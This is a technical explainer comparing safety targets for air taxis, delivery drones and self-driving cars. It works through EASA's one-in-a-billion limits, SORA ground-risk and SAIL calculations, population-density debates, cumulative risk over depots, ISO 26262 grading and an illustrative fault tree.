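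EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) also widen the definition of a catastrophe. For an airliner, the FAA's category normally means multiple deaths. In Category Enhanced, one expected death is enough, including a death on the ground. For flights that avoid cities and carry no paying passengers, EASA allows a less strict "Category Basic", with limits from one in ten million to one in a billion depending on the number of seats. Even these are a step stricter than the limits for small aeroplanes with the same number of passengers. In the EASA paper *Special Condition VTOL*, Tauszig explains that the agency considered the new flight controls and motors too different from those of older aircraft to use the same limits.

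An aircraft in Category Enhanced must also be able to continue to a suitable landing site after any failure, or combination of failures, that is not extremely improbable. Tauszig gives the example of an aircraft with eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. There are 28 possible pairs, so the chance of losing two in the same hour is about three in ten million (28 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000), which is far too likely to ignore. The chance of losing three is about six in 100 billion, which is below the one-in-a-billion limit. The maker must therefore plan for losing two batteries. This cuts the remaining range to between two and four nautical miles, depending on how far into the flight it happens, and the operator must choose a route that always has a landing site within that distance. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore determines how many landing sites a company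 needs over a city.

The requirement looks modest in Tauszig's comparison with other transport in the EU, although it sounds extreme. The eVTOL rows come from a simulation of short flights within a city.

| Way of travelling | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres |
|---|---|
| Motorcycle or other powered two-wheeler | 37 |
| eVTOL, limit of one in 100 million | 8.3 |
| Car | 2.7 |
| eVTOL, limit of one in a billion | 0.83 |
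| Bus or coach | 0.23 |
| Train | 0.10 |
| Airliner | 0.06 |

The eVTOL rows include only random system failures, while the others include every cause of death. Tauszig notes that operational causes, such as pilot error, are thought to make conventional aircraft about ten times less safe than system failures alone would. If the same holds for eVTOLs, the 0.83 becomes about 8, roughly three times the figure for cars. A pilotless aircraft would avoid some pilot errors but add ground crew and software errors. Tauszig accepts that a stricter limit would be desirable, but says the practical reason for stopping at one in a billion is that analysis becomes difficult with smaller probabilities.

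None of this yet amounts to a European standard for pilotless air taxis. Aviation Today (2019) reported that EASA had written the first version to be compatible with remote piloting and autonomy, but had not yet addressed either.

### Deaths on the ground and collisions in the air

For drones in the EU's middle risk category, the main target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. The target appears in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the current version of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). SORA uses the target to calculate how often an operator may lose control of a drone, given what is on the ground below.

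Europe's figures of "one in a million" for drones and "one in a billion" for air taxis count different things, so they don't mean that drones may be a thousand times more dangerous. The air taxi figure applies separately to each way the aircraft's equipment could cause a catastrophe. The drone figure applies to deaths from all causes combined, including operator mistakes. A drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours can still meet its target if fewer than one crash in a hundred kills somebody. An air taxi can't rely on most crashes being non-fatal, because it carries people.

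Most of the gap between the airliner and drone targets disappears when the Concorde arithmetic is reversed. If an airliner has a hundred failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, their combined probability is one in ten million. If systems cause a tenth of accidents, the total for all causes is one in a million. The airliner target therefore began as one severe accident per million flight hours, and the drone target is one death on the ground per million flight hours.

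EASA chose the drone values so that drones would pose no greater risk to third parties than crewed aviation does, a level it regards as socially acceptable. The same risk per flight hour can still mean many more deaths if drones fly many more hours over people's homes. A thousand drones each flying three hours a day would log about 1.1 million hours a year, so a city with that many could have about one death a year and still meet the target. By comparison, road crashes kill roughly 110 people a year in an American city of a million.

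The target also leaves out injuries. EASA reasonably counts deaths because they are clearly defined and almost always reported, but small drones are much more likely to injure people than to kill them.

SORA has separate targets for collisions with crewed aircraft. The limit is one collision per ten million flight hours in airspace where pilots mainly keep themselves apart by looking out, and one per billion where air traffic controllers separate the aircraft. The stricter limit matters for cities because many lie partly under the controlled airspace around an airport, where a collision could involve a full airliner. SORA does not yet address collisions between drones, though EASA expects companies with many flights to have a way of keeping their own drones apart.

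### Standards for cars

The usual phrase in car safety is "absence of unreasonable risk". American law has defined vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk since 1966, and the industry's main standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, uses the same idea. For the most critical functions, the standard's target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours, only ten times looser than aviation's. But a car whose hardware works perfectly can still fail to distinguish a lorry from the sky, and ISO 26262 sets no limit on deaths. In the United States, the company largely decides what risk is unreasonable, though a regulator or jury can later disagree.

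The target "better than the average driver" can at least be compared with data. But a self-driving car could meet it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. In about 30% of American road deaths, at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act aims for safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers", wording close to the test that British courts already use for careless driving. An inspector can judge one bad manoeuvre against this standard without waiting for statistics from millions of miles of driving, but the wording leaves much open to argument. The UN's rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways makes a similar standard more specific by modelling a skilled driver's reactions when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4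 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the system should avoid any collision that this driver would avoid.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is the one clear exception to the road sector's preference for stating safety targets in words. It suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing cars, lorries and buses. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The limit is ten times stricter per hour than the drone target, although it covers everyone killed, while the drone target covers only people on the ground.

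### Turning hours into miles

At an illustrative speed of 60 mph, a drone fleet covers 60 million miles in a million hours, so the target of one death per million hours equals about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's early estimates put the US road death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.2 in 2024. A drone fleet exactly on target would thus look about one and a half times as deadly per mile as American traffic. At 30 mph the drone figure doubles to 3.3, and at 90 mph it falls to 1.1, the same as the road rate.

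The figures are close but not directly comparable, because about four-fifths of the people killed on American roads are inside vehicles or on motorcycles, and a delivery drone has nobody aboard. Pedestrians and cyclists are the nearest equivalent to people under a flight path, and they die at a rate of a little over 0.2 per 100 million miles. The drone target allows seven or eight times that rate.

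The drone target is also a ceiling, and EASA backs it with assumptions meant to be conservative, so real operations should do better. The road figure is what actually happened. However, a drone usually makes a return trip for each parcel, while a delivery van drops off a hundred on one round. To judge whether drone delivery makes its street safer, a household would need deaths per parcel, which neither figure provides.

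### Should cars meet aviation's standard?

Lala, Landwehr and Meyer argue that "better than the average driver" is far too weak a standard. Roughly 36,500 people were killed on American roads in 2018, so if machines took over all the driving and were only slightly safer, they would still kill nearly 100 people a day. The reaction when a single Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, suggests to them that society would not accept this. Even cars 100 times safer than today's drivers would kill 365 people a year. They point out that aviation set the required failure rate for fly-by-wire 100 to 1,000 times lower than that of highly trained pilots, and they count no deaths from fly-by-wire systems in more than 25 years.

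An aviation-like target of one death per billion vehicle hours would be very demanding for cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a talk by Lala (2019), converts the 2016 US road death rate to about one death per two million vehicle hours, assuming an average speed of 40 mph. The target rate would be 500 times lower, or about 75 American deaths a year.

Lala concedes that fault-tolerant systems cost more to design, build and maintain. An airline can spread the cost of spare computers over decades of flights with hundreds of passengers, while a car maker has to recover the cost for each car from a few buyers. Lala and two co-authors argue that cars can use a cheaper design, because after a failure a car only has to keep working until it reaches the roadside. The automatic landing systems of early 1970s jumbo jets also needed extreme reliability for only a few minutes at a time, and achieved it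 with two or three computer channels.

That addresses the hardware problem fairly well but does much less for errors of judgement, which are the harder problem in driving. Comparing three identical computers won't reveal an error if all three misread a cyclist's hand signal. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target doesn't cover such errors either, as the JAA's exclusion of software shows, so Lala, Landwehr and Meyer are asking cars to meet, for all deaths, a number that aviation applies to one equipment failure condition at a time. A strict translation of the Concorde arithmetic, with all causes added back, would allow one severe accident per million hours. American drivers already average less than one death per million hours. Airliners are so much safer per mile largely because of their speed and decades of improvement beyond the original target.

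The strongest objection to strict safety targets is that people die in crashes while the technology is held back. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This result depends on the cars continuing to improve after their introduction and on the public tolerating crashes in the meantime. If a bad crash led governments to ban the technology, much of the benefit would be lost.

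Lala replies with the moral argument that it is hard to justify the deaths of innocent people on the grounds that others were saved. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a death caused by a machine counts for more than one it failed to prevent. Someone who counts them equally should accept a modest improvement in safety now, if it is real. It is difficult to check whether a new system is safer, which is a better reason for caution than the comparison with airliners.

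### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that the public demands much more than "slightly better than average". In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of traffic deaths, with some judging human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one, an improvement that Lala, Landwehr and Meyer consider insufficient.

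Part of the public demand for very safe self-driving cars comes from people's opinion of their own driving. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The studies also found that people are generally reluctant to trust algorithms, and that neither attitude was easy to change. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults in November 2021, 87% wanted a higher standard for testing driverless cars than for other cars.

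These surveys are better evidence of how people will react to a crash than of what they will buy. The questions are hypothetical, and few respondents have a feel for the difference between one death in a hundred million miles and one in a billion. Someone who demands a hundredfold improvement in safety in a questionnaire may still take a robotaxi because it is cheap and nearby.

Pedestrians under a flight path do not choose the risk, as passengers do when they buy a ticket. Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), estimated from accident statistics that the public accepts risks it chooses, such as skiing, that are about 1,000 times as great as those it does not choose. The exact multiple is doubtful because he inferred it from the risks society had tolerated, without asking people what they found acceptable. EASA's decision to give people below an air taxi the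 same protection as its fare-paying passengers is consistent with the finding that people accept less risk when they have not chosen it.

Attitudes to aircraft overhead are less hostile than those results might suggest. In a survey of about 4,000 European residents that EASA commissioned and published in 2021, 83% had a positive first reaction to drones and air taxis in cities, 64% said they would probably use drone services, and 49% said the same of air taxis. Tauszig reports that 37% ranked safety among their top three concerns, more than any other single item, and 29% ranked security among them. Noise and environmental effects each reached about 38% when their separate components were added together. The study advised regulators to make the new aircraft as safe as existing aviation for both passengers and people on the ground.

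Tauszig presents EASA's two categories as a response to such expectations, but the agency set its one-in-a-billion limit for flights over cities in July 2019, about two years before it published the survey. The survey may support that limit, but it cannot have been the reason for it.

In a 2017 Pew survey of about 4,100 American adults, 54% said drones should not be allowed to fly near people's homes. Most respondents had seen only hobby drones, and they were probably as concerned about privacy as about falling objects. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how safe a delivery drone must be, but better evidence that meeting a safety target will not by itself make people welcome drones over their gardens.

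## Calculating the risk to people below

If an operator's drones are allowed to cause at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, how often they can crash depends on how many people are below and how much ground a crash covers. Aviation authorities have built this calculation into SORA, a ten-step process. The operator starts with the drone's size and speed and the population under its route, and ends with a grade that determines how much safety evidence the operator must produce.

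### The formula

Expected deaths per flight hour are the product of five numbers:

deaths per hour = loss-of-control rate × people per unit area × critical area × share of people without shelter × chance that a hit is fatal

The loss-of-control rate includes every situation that contingency procedures cannot handle or whose outcome depends largely on luck, which is how EASA defines loss of control of the operation. Examples are a drone leaving its route while the pilot can do nothing about it, even if it later comes down in an empty field, and any unplanned use of the system that cuts the motors to end a flight. The critical area is the area of ground where the crash would probably kill anyone standing there. EASA calculates it by adding up every spot where the drone would hit a person, including while it slides after landing.

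A suburb with 5,000 people per square kilometre has 0.005 people per square metre. If the critical area is 8 square metres, a crash hits 0.04 people on average, or one person in every 25 crashes. If nobody has shelter and every hit is fatal, the operator can lose control at most once every 40,000 flight hours to stay within one death per million flight hours. A company with 100 drones, each flying three hours a day, would fly 40,000 hours in a little over four months.

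Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. If nine in ten people are under roofs that would stop the drone, the limit loosens to one loss of control in 4,000 hours. If twice as many people are outside as the operator assumed, it tightens to one in 80,000 hours.

### How much ground a crash covers

The critical area depends on how the aircraft comes down. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) give two models. One comes from JARUS, the group of national aviation authorities that wrote SORA, and assumes that the aircraft glides into the ground at 35 degrees and then slides.

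The model treats a person as a cylinder 1.8 metres tall and 60 centimetres wide. A five-kilogram drone just over one metre across, flying at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), travels its last 2.6 metres below head height, so it would hit anyone standing there. It then slides another 4.2 metres before its energy drops to 290 joules, which EASA treats as too little to kill. The drone and a person have a combined width of 1.6 metres, so the danger zone is a strip that wide and 6.7 metres long, plus rounded ends, or about 12.8 square metres. EASA then takes off 40% because obstacles would stop some drones early. That leaves 7.7 square metres, close to the 8 in the example above.

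EASA leaves out the slide for drones of one metre or less. If the same drone were two centimetres narrower, its critical area would be 5.1 square metres, a third less, although it would hit the ground in almost the same way.

EASA's other model applies to multirotors that fall at an angle steeper than 60 degrees. It multiplies the area of a circle slightly wider than the drone by a safety factor of 2.3 to 7, to allow for bouncing and flying pieces of rotor. This gives a critical area of 4.6 square metres for a one-metre drone. The operator must commit to a minimum flying height, because a drone that loses power at low height is still moving forward when it hits the ground. EASA raised the smallest safety factor from 1.1 to 2.3 after testing the model in simulations, which more than doubled the critical area of small multirotors.

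A respondent to EASA's consultation objected that a drone can also fly into the ground under control, for instance by landing in the wrong place, and could then sweep a much larger area. The respondent suggested limiting the models to lower-risk flights. EASA partly accepted the comment and clarified its definitions, but the final guidelines contain no such limit.

### From the formula to a SAIL

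SORA turns the formula into a scale called the ground risk class. A tenfold rise in either population or critical area adds one to the class. EASA's table gives a round value of the critical area for each aircraft size. An aircraft must meet both the size limit and the speed limit of its column.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
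| Critical area | 6.5 m² | 65 m² | 650 m² | 6,500 m² |
| Nobody uninvolved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

An operator may calculate its own critical area instead. In EASA's example, a drone 3.4 metres across belongs in the 8-metre column, but its calculated critical area is only 62 square metres, so the operator may use the 3-metre column.

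The ground risk class helps determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. Each step up assumes a loss-of-control rate ten times lower. The following table assumes the drone will meet almost no crewed aircraft.

| SAIL | Ground risk class | Assumed limit on losses of control | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | 1 in 10 hours | Maker's statement can be enough |
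| II | 3 | 1 in 100 hours | Maker's statement can be enough |
| III | 4 | 1 in 1,000 hours | Maker's statement can be enough |
| IV | 5 | 1 in 10,000 hours | EASA, in a design verification report |
| V | 6 | 1 in 100,000 hours | EASA, in a type certificate |
| VI | 7 | 1 in a million hours | EASA, in a type certificate |

The small drone over the suburb is in class 5, which leads to SAIL IV and a limit of one loss of control in 10,000 hours. The formula allowed one in 40,000, so SORA looks four times more lenient. Part of the gap comes from the critical area. With EASA's figure of 6.5 square metres, the formula gives one in 32,500 hours. The rest comes from rounding, because SORA sets a single rate for all densities from 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre. That rate matches the formula at about 1,500, so SORA is about three times more lenient than the formula at the top of the band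 and about three times stricter at the bottom.

EASA relies on cautious assumptions elsewhere to cover the difference. The table assumes that everyone is outdoors and that every hit is fatal, and it applies the density of the most crowded part of the route to the whole route. These assumptions easily outweigh a factor of three in a residential street at three in the morning, but they may not in a market square at noon, where most people are outdoors.

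### Roofs, parachutes and observers

Operators can lower their ground risk class with what SORA calls mitigations. If most people below are indoors and the drone could not break through an ordinary roof, the class drops by one, or by two with stronger evidence. Flying only when few people are about can also lower it by one or two, and watching the ground and steering around people lowers it by one. A parachute or anything else that softens the impact lowers it by one or two. Each one-class drop should correspond to roughly a 90% reduction in risk. *D2-MIL-UAS-SPECIFIC*, the European Defence Agency's method for military drones, similarly has a shelter factor and a separate allowance for reducing impact energy.

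A good parachute should reduce the number of people killed each time a company loses control of a drone, but it doesn't make the drone more reliable. If it cuts that number to a tenth, the company could lose control ten times as often and still meet the target. More drones would then come down, though more gently, and the calculation leaves out any broken arms or damaged cars.

EASA grades each mitigation on its integrity, meaning how well it reduces the risk, and its assurance, meaning how well the evidence supports that. The overall grade is the lower of the two. An excellent parachute backed only by the operator's word is therefore graded low, which does not reduce the calculated risk. A parachute also lets the drone drift further, so the operator has to recalculate the area at risk.

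### Other aircraft

SORA grades the chance of meeting crewed aircraft separately, in four air risk classes from a to d. Class a covers airspace that crewed aircraft rarely use, such as a reserved zone. Class d covers the busiest airspace, typically around large airports. The SAIL depends on whichever is worse, the ground risk or the air risk. Class c requires at least SAIL IV, and class d requires SAIL VI even for the smallest drones.

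Over a city, the air risk often matters more than the population does. Uncontrolled airspace over an urban area normally starts in air risk class c, even close to the ground. A one-metre delivery drone whose ground risk class has fallen to 3, because roofs shelter people and the drone has a parachute, therefore still needs SAIL IV unless its operator can lower the air risk too. Keeping the drone in sight of the pilot or an observer lowers the air risk by one class, but a company that delivers across town would need a chain of observers. EASA assumes that an observer cannot spot other aircraft more than about 3.7 km away.

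A drone flying out of sight must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft, and the requirements get stricter as the air risk class rises. In class b, below 500 feet, EASA expects the drone to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending rapidly to a height where no crewed aircraft would be. Over a city, that brings the drone closer to the people below.

### What each SAIL requires

SORA lists 17 safety objectives in areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and drone design. An operator has to show that it meets only eight of them at SAIL I, at the lowest of three levels, but all 17 at SAIL VI, at the highest level. SORA requires essential components to be designed to an airworthiness standard starting at SAIL IV.

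The level also affects who looks at the evidence. At the low level, the operator declares that it meets the objective, and the authority may ask for proof. At the medium level, the operator normally has to submit the evidence, and at the high level, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim. If an operator claims the highest credit for a parachute or for containment, its national authority should require a verification report from EASA for that feature, whatever the SAIL.

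The biggest change for a drone maker therefore comes between SAIL III and IV, when EASA's engineers start examining its work. In Britain, the CAA can certify a drone configuration under its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, and an operator can then rely on that certificate when describing its aircraft in these assessments.

### Keeping the drone in its area

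The ground risk class covers the planned route and a margin around it. The operator plans a contingency volume next to the route, in which the crew tries to bring a straying drone back. A ground risk buffer surrounds that volume, and a drone out of control should come down there. The simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 120 metres needs 120 metres on either side.

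If the drone flies beyond the buffer, it may reach people whom the calculation left out. SORA uses the term "containment" for the measures that prevent this, often a system that cuts the motors at the boundary. The operator must consider the surrounding area out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. The containment requirement depends on the average population in that area, the size of the drone, the SAIL and any large crowds within a kilometre.

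For a drone up to three metres across, flying over people who mostly have shelter, SAIL II requires low containment if the surrounding area averages fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre and medium containment if it averages between 5,000 and 50,000. A crowd of more than 40,000 people nearby raises the requirement to high, and a crowd of more than 400,000 puts the flight outside SORA. At SAIL IV, only a crowd of more than 400,000 requires more than low containment, because the drone should go out of control 100 times less often than at SAIL II.

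### Air taxis and people on board

Suppose a pilotless aircraft 12 metres across with a top speed of 60 metres per second flies over a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre. EASA's critical area for it is 6,500 square metres, so a crash would kill 65 people if everyone there were outdoors. To stay within one death per million hours, the operator could lose control only once in 65 million hours. SAIL VI, the highest level, assumes one loss of control per million hours, which is 65 times too many.

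In EASA's table this aircraft is in class 9. SORA only covers classes up to 7, and higher classes need full certification. The figure of 65 is cautious, because an aircraft that dropped vertically would cover much less ground and many people would be indoors. But a roof offers little protection from an aircraft weighing a tonne or more. A parachute with the highest credit would lower the class to 7 and put the flight in SAIL VI, which requires a type certificate anyway. The EH216-S, which is roughly six metres across, would be in class 8 over the same district.

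EASA also excludes any flight that carries people, whatever its ground risk class. The SORA target covers only people not involved in the flight, so the formula has no term for passengers. A two-seat aircraft flying over empty fields could crash once in 100 hours, killing its passengers, and still comfortably meet the target. The UK CAA's version has the same exclusion.

### Crash rates that nobody has measured

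The weakest input is the loss-of-control rate. SORA assumes that an operator who meets the objectives for SAIL IV will lose control no more than once per 10,000 flight hours, but the operator doesn't have to demonstrate that rate with flight records. EASA calls the SAIL "not quantitative" and describes the list of objectives as the experience of many experts. That is a reasonable basis for a list, but it doesn't show that meeting the objectives at medium robustness makes a drone ten times more reliable than meeting them at low robustness. If the true rate were ten times higher than assumed, the number of deaths would be too, and only accident records could reveal the error.

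At SAIL V and VI, EASA also sets numerical limits for the drone's own failures. In its *Comment-Response Document*, EASA replies to engineers and national authorities who questioned these limits during a consultation. At SAIL VI, the operator may lose control at most once in a million hours. EASA assumes that technical failures cause a tenth of those losses and that a drone has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Each condition may therefore occur at most once in 100 million hours at SAIL VI, and at most once in ten million hours at SAIL V.

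This calculation is the same as the one for light aircraft. EASA admits that equipment may cause a larger share of losses in drones, which are more automated and leave less to the crew, but says it has no data to justify another figure. Keeping the share at 10% is cautious because it makes the limit on equipment stricter. EASA also admits that a complex drone may have more than ten catastrophic failure conditions, in which case the limit is too lenient. It expects the two errors to roughly offset each other and promises to review the numbers when it has more accident data.

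Several respondents complained that the limits were stricter than those for comparable crewed aircraft. EASA answered that the limits for crewed aircraft are mainly meant to protect the people on board. It cited a JARUS comparison of accident rates, in which deaths on the ground were about a hundred times rarer than fatal accidents. SORA assumes that one loss of control in ten kills somebody on the ground at SAIL V, and that every one does at SAIL VI. For a drone that flies mainly over a city, these assumptions are probably closer to the true risk than the accident record of light aircraft, which spend much of their time over countryside and have pilots who steer away from houses.

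The calculation also assumes that fly-aways end quickly. The operator considers the distance the drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 km. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers 4.5 km in that time, so its operator need consider only 5 km, even if the drone has 20 minutes of battery left and could fly 30 km. The three-minute rule is reasonable if the crew or an automatic system usually ends a fly-away within that time, but they may be unable to stop a drone that has lost its link and its position.

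### Peak or average population

SORA uses the population density of the most crowded part of the planned area. Outside that area, where a fly-away could go in any direction, it uses the average density. The choice between peak and average makes a large difference for routes that cross a city. If a drone spends nine minutes over suburbs with 1,000 people per square kilometre and one minute over a centre with 10,000, the average is 1,900 and the peak is 10,000, which is one ground risk class higher.

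The average population density is the mathematically correct figure for calculating expected deaths per hour. Using the peak density protects the people in the centre, whose risk is not reduced by the nine minutes the drone spends over quieter areas before reaching them. Cernan, Denele and Markert report in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that operators used to average the density, and that JARUS considers averaging more suitable for crewed aviation, where the passengers bear the risk throughout the flight.

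Two consultants and an employee of a drone operator object to the size of the map squares that SORA recommends for measuring population density, which are 200 metres wide for flights below about 150 metres. A lone house with four people gives a density of 4 per square kilometre on a one-kilometre grid, but 100 on the finer grid. In a real example, a single house with five people put a drone in the three-metre class into SAIL IV, while the previous version of SORA had put it in SAIL III. The critics propose averaging the most crowded square with its eight neighbours and using the result if it falls in a lower class.

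Their criticism is reasonable for farmland, but their fix would do little for cities, where the neighbouring squares are usually crowded too. It could also hide a tower block surrounded by car parks. The text that EASA adopted in September 2025 still uses the fine grid and the most crowded square. Operators who think a map is wrong can submit satellite images, site inspections or local knowledge, and the authority decides whether to accept them.

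Population maps can also underestimate how many people are below an aircraft. Census figures count people where they live, so an office district or shopping street can look almost empty. EASA lets authorities require corrected maps for such places. EASA's own online map gives each area a single value for all hours, though later versions may add layers that vary with time. For now, the calculated risk of a lunchtime flight over a business district may be much lower than the actual risk.

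### Many flights over the same street

SORA limits deaths per flight hour, regardless of how many hours the drones fly. Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, examined the European and American rules of the time and found that none accounted for the risk that builds up when many drones fly over the same people. SORA has since changed in other respects, but its target is still a rate per flight hour.

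The Delft researchers propose three measures. Collective risk is the expected number of third-party deaths in an area in a year, including people aboard other aircraft. Collective ground risk counts only the deaths on the ground. Individual risk is the chance that an unprotected person who stayed at one spot all year would be killed by one of the flights. To find it, an analyst multiplies together the chances of surviving each flight and subtracts the result from one. When the risk from each flight is tiny, adding up the risks gives practically the same answer.

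Suppose a thousand drones fly a total of about 1.1 million hours a year over a city of 200 square kilometres. At one loss of control per 40,000 hours, about 27 drones a year go out of control. If they come down evenly across the city, each with a critical area of 8 square metres, a person at any one spot has about a one-in-a-million chance of being killed in a year. The risk is already at the limit the Netherlands sets for populated areas near airports and hazardous installations, which is one in a million a year.

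However, drone traffic is not spread evenly. Every flight starts and ends at a depot, so a street next to one might have ten times the average traffic overhead. People there would face ten times the Dutch limit even if every operator met its target per flight hour. If three more companies opened depots nearby, the risk would rise again, but none of their applications to fly would show the increase.

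Jiang and colleagues also found that the European methods left out people killed on the ground by wreckage from a midair collision, while the FAA's method for controlled airspace included them.

Regulators do not seem to have directly addressed accumulated risk. EASA's comparison with crewed aviation covers the risk per flight hour but not the number of hours flown. Cernan and colleagues note that one of SORA's technical annexes lets an operator consider how long people are exposed, and that this could restrict repeated flights under the same approval. That would limit one operator but not its competitors. Part 108's proposed density categories also apply to each operator separately.

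A single operator cannot control the total risk, so only a public authority could limit it. The Dutch already use contours of individual risk to decide what people may build near airports, and a city could draw similar contours around drone depots. The city would need every operator's flight hours and routes, and a way to divide the permitted risk among operators, which would probably be harder politically.

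### How road engineers estimate risk

Car engineers also multiply likelihood by harm, but they start from driving situations. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, they consider a possible malfunction, such as unwanted steering, in a particular situation, such as driving on a motorway. They grade exposure (how often the car is in that situation) from 1 to 4. They grade severity (the harm to people if a crash follows) and controllability (how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the crash) from 1 to 3.

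Engineers add the three grades to get an integrity level. A total of 10 gives level D, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Unwanted steering at motorway speed scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, so the steering system needs level D. If the same fault could occur only in a situation the car rarely meets, with an exposure grade of 2, the total would be 8 and level B would be enough. Level D is the strictest level for a car component, much as SAIL VI is for a drone flight. But controllability assumes that somebody can react, and in a car with no driver, engineers can count only on other road users.

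These grades cover equipment failures. For a working system that makes a bad decision, engineers estimate the risk of each scenario as its frequency, times the chance that the car crashes in it, times the chance that the crash is fatal. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every ten hours, the system fails to avoid a collision once in a million such cases, and one collision in 50 is fatal. This scenario would then cause two deaths per billion hours. Fifty equally dangerous scenarios would together reach the EU's suggested limit of one death per ten million hours.

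Population maps have no comparable role for self-driving cars, because the number of residents in an area is a poor guide to whom a car will hit. A car stays on the road, and when it goes wrong it normally stops within about a hundred metres. Most of the people at risk are in other vehicles or crossing in front of it, and many live elsewhere. A motorway through empty country has almost no residents beside it but many people a car could hit. The risk also depends on how people behave, since a pedestrian can step out of a car's way or into its path. A person under a falling drone usually has no time to move, so the number of people per square kilometre is a fair approximation of exposure.

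Engineers can use recorded driving to measure how often cars meet common scenarios, so they have better data than drone operators have on loss of control. But the drone formula works without knowing why the drone fell, as long as the rate of loss of control is right. The road estimate needs a complete list of what can go wrong in traffic, because it leaves out the risk from any situation nobody has thought of.

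## Failure analysis and development records

Under SORA, regulators take a drone's loss-of-control rate largely on trust, but the maker of an air taxi must estimate how often each catastrophic failure would happen and justify the estimate to the regulator. For parts that break, engineers multiply failure rates together, which works only if the parts fail independently. Software has no such rate, so the regulator reviews records of how the company wrote and checked it. Car makers use similar methods, but no US federal authority has to approve the result.

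### What happens if the controls fail

Engineers designing a pilotless two-seat air taxi with eight rotors and no wings, for example, begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list everything the aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if it stopped doing each thing or did it wrongly. They start this before choosing the computers and motors, because the answers determine how many of each the aircraft needs.

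The engineers class total loss of flight control as catastrophic because the aircraft cannot glide, so the people aboard would probably die, and perhaps people below as well. Other failures are harder to classify. A computer that commands full power on one side may be more dangerous than one that stops sending commands, because a backup can easily detect the missing commands and take over. The FAA also warns airliner makers that failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. Losing the battery gauge or diverting to a more distant landing site is tolerable alone, but an aircraft that suffers both may run out of power on the way.

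Unlike an ordinary aeroplane, which has separate surfaces for steering, a multirotor steers with the same motors that hold it up. EASA therefore expects eVTOL makers to apply flight-control safety targets to the motors as well. In May 2026 EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, published a generic example of an eVTOL hazard assessment for makers to follow (*New Publication*, 2026).

### The fault tree

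The engineers then draw a fault tree. They put the catastrophe at the top and work downwards through everything that could cause it. They add the probabilities of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiply them when several must happen together.

Suppose the air taxi has three flight computers, any one of which can fly it, and two power networks, either of which can supply everything. The aircraft stays controllable after losing any two rotors, but not three. Each flight lasts one hour and begins with everything working. The failure rates below are illustrative.

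| Way to lose control | Failure rate of each part | Calculation | Times per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three computers fail | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1/10,000³ | 0.001 |
| Both power networks fail | 1 in 50,000 hours | 1/50,000² | 0.4 |
| Any three rotors fail | 1 in 10,000 hours | 56 × 1/10,000³ | 0.056 |
| Total | | | 0.457 |

There are 56 ways to pick three rotors out of eight, which brings the total to about one loss of control in 2.2 billion hours, within the limit of one in a billion. This low rate comes entirely from multiplying the failure probabilities, because no individual part is unusually reliable. A fleet of 100 such aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would have a computer failure about every four days.

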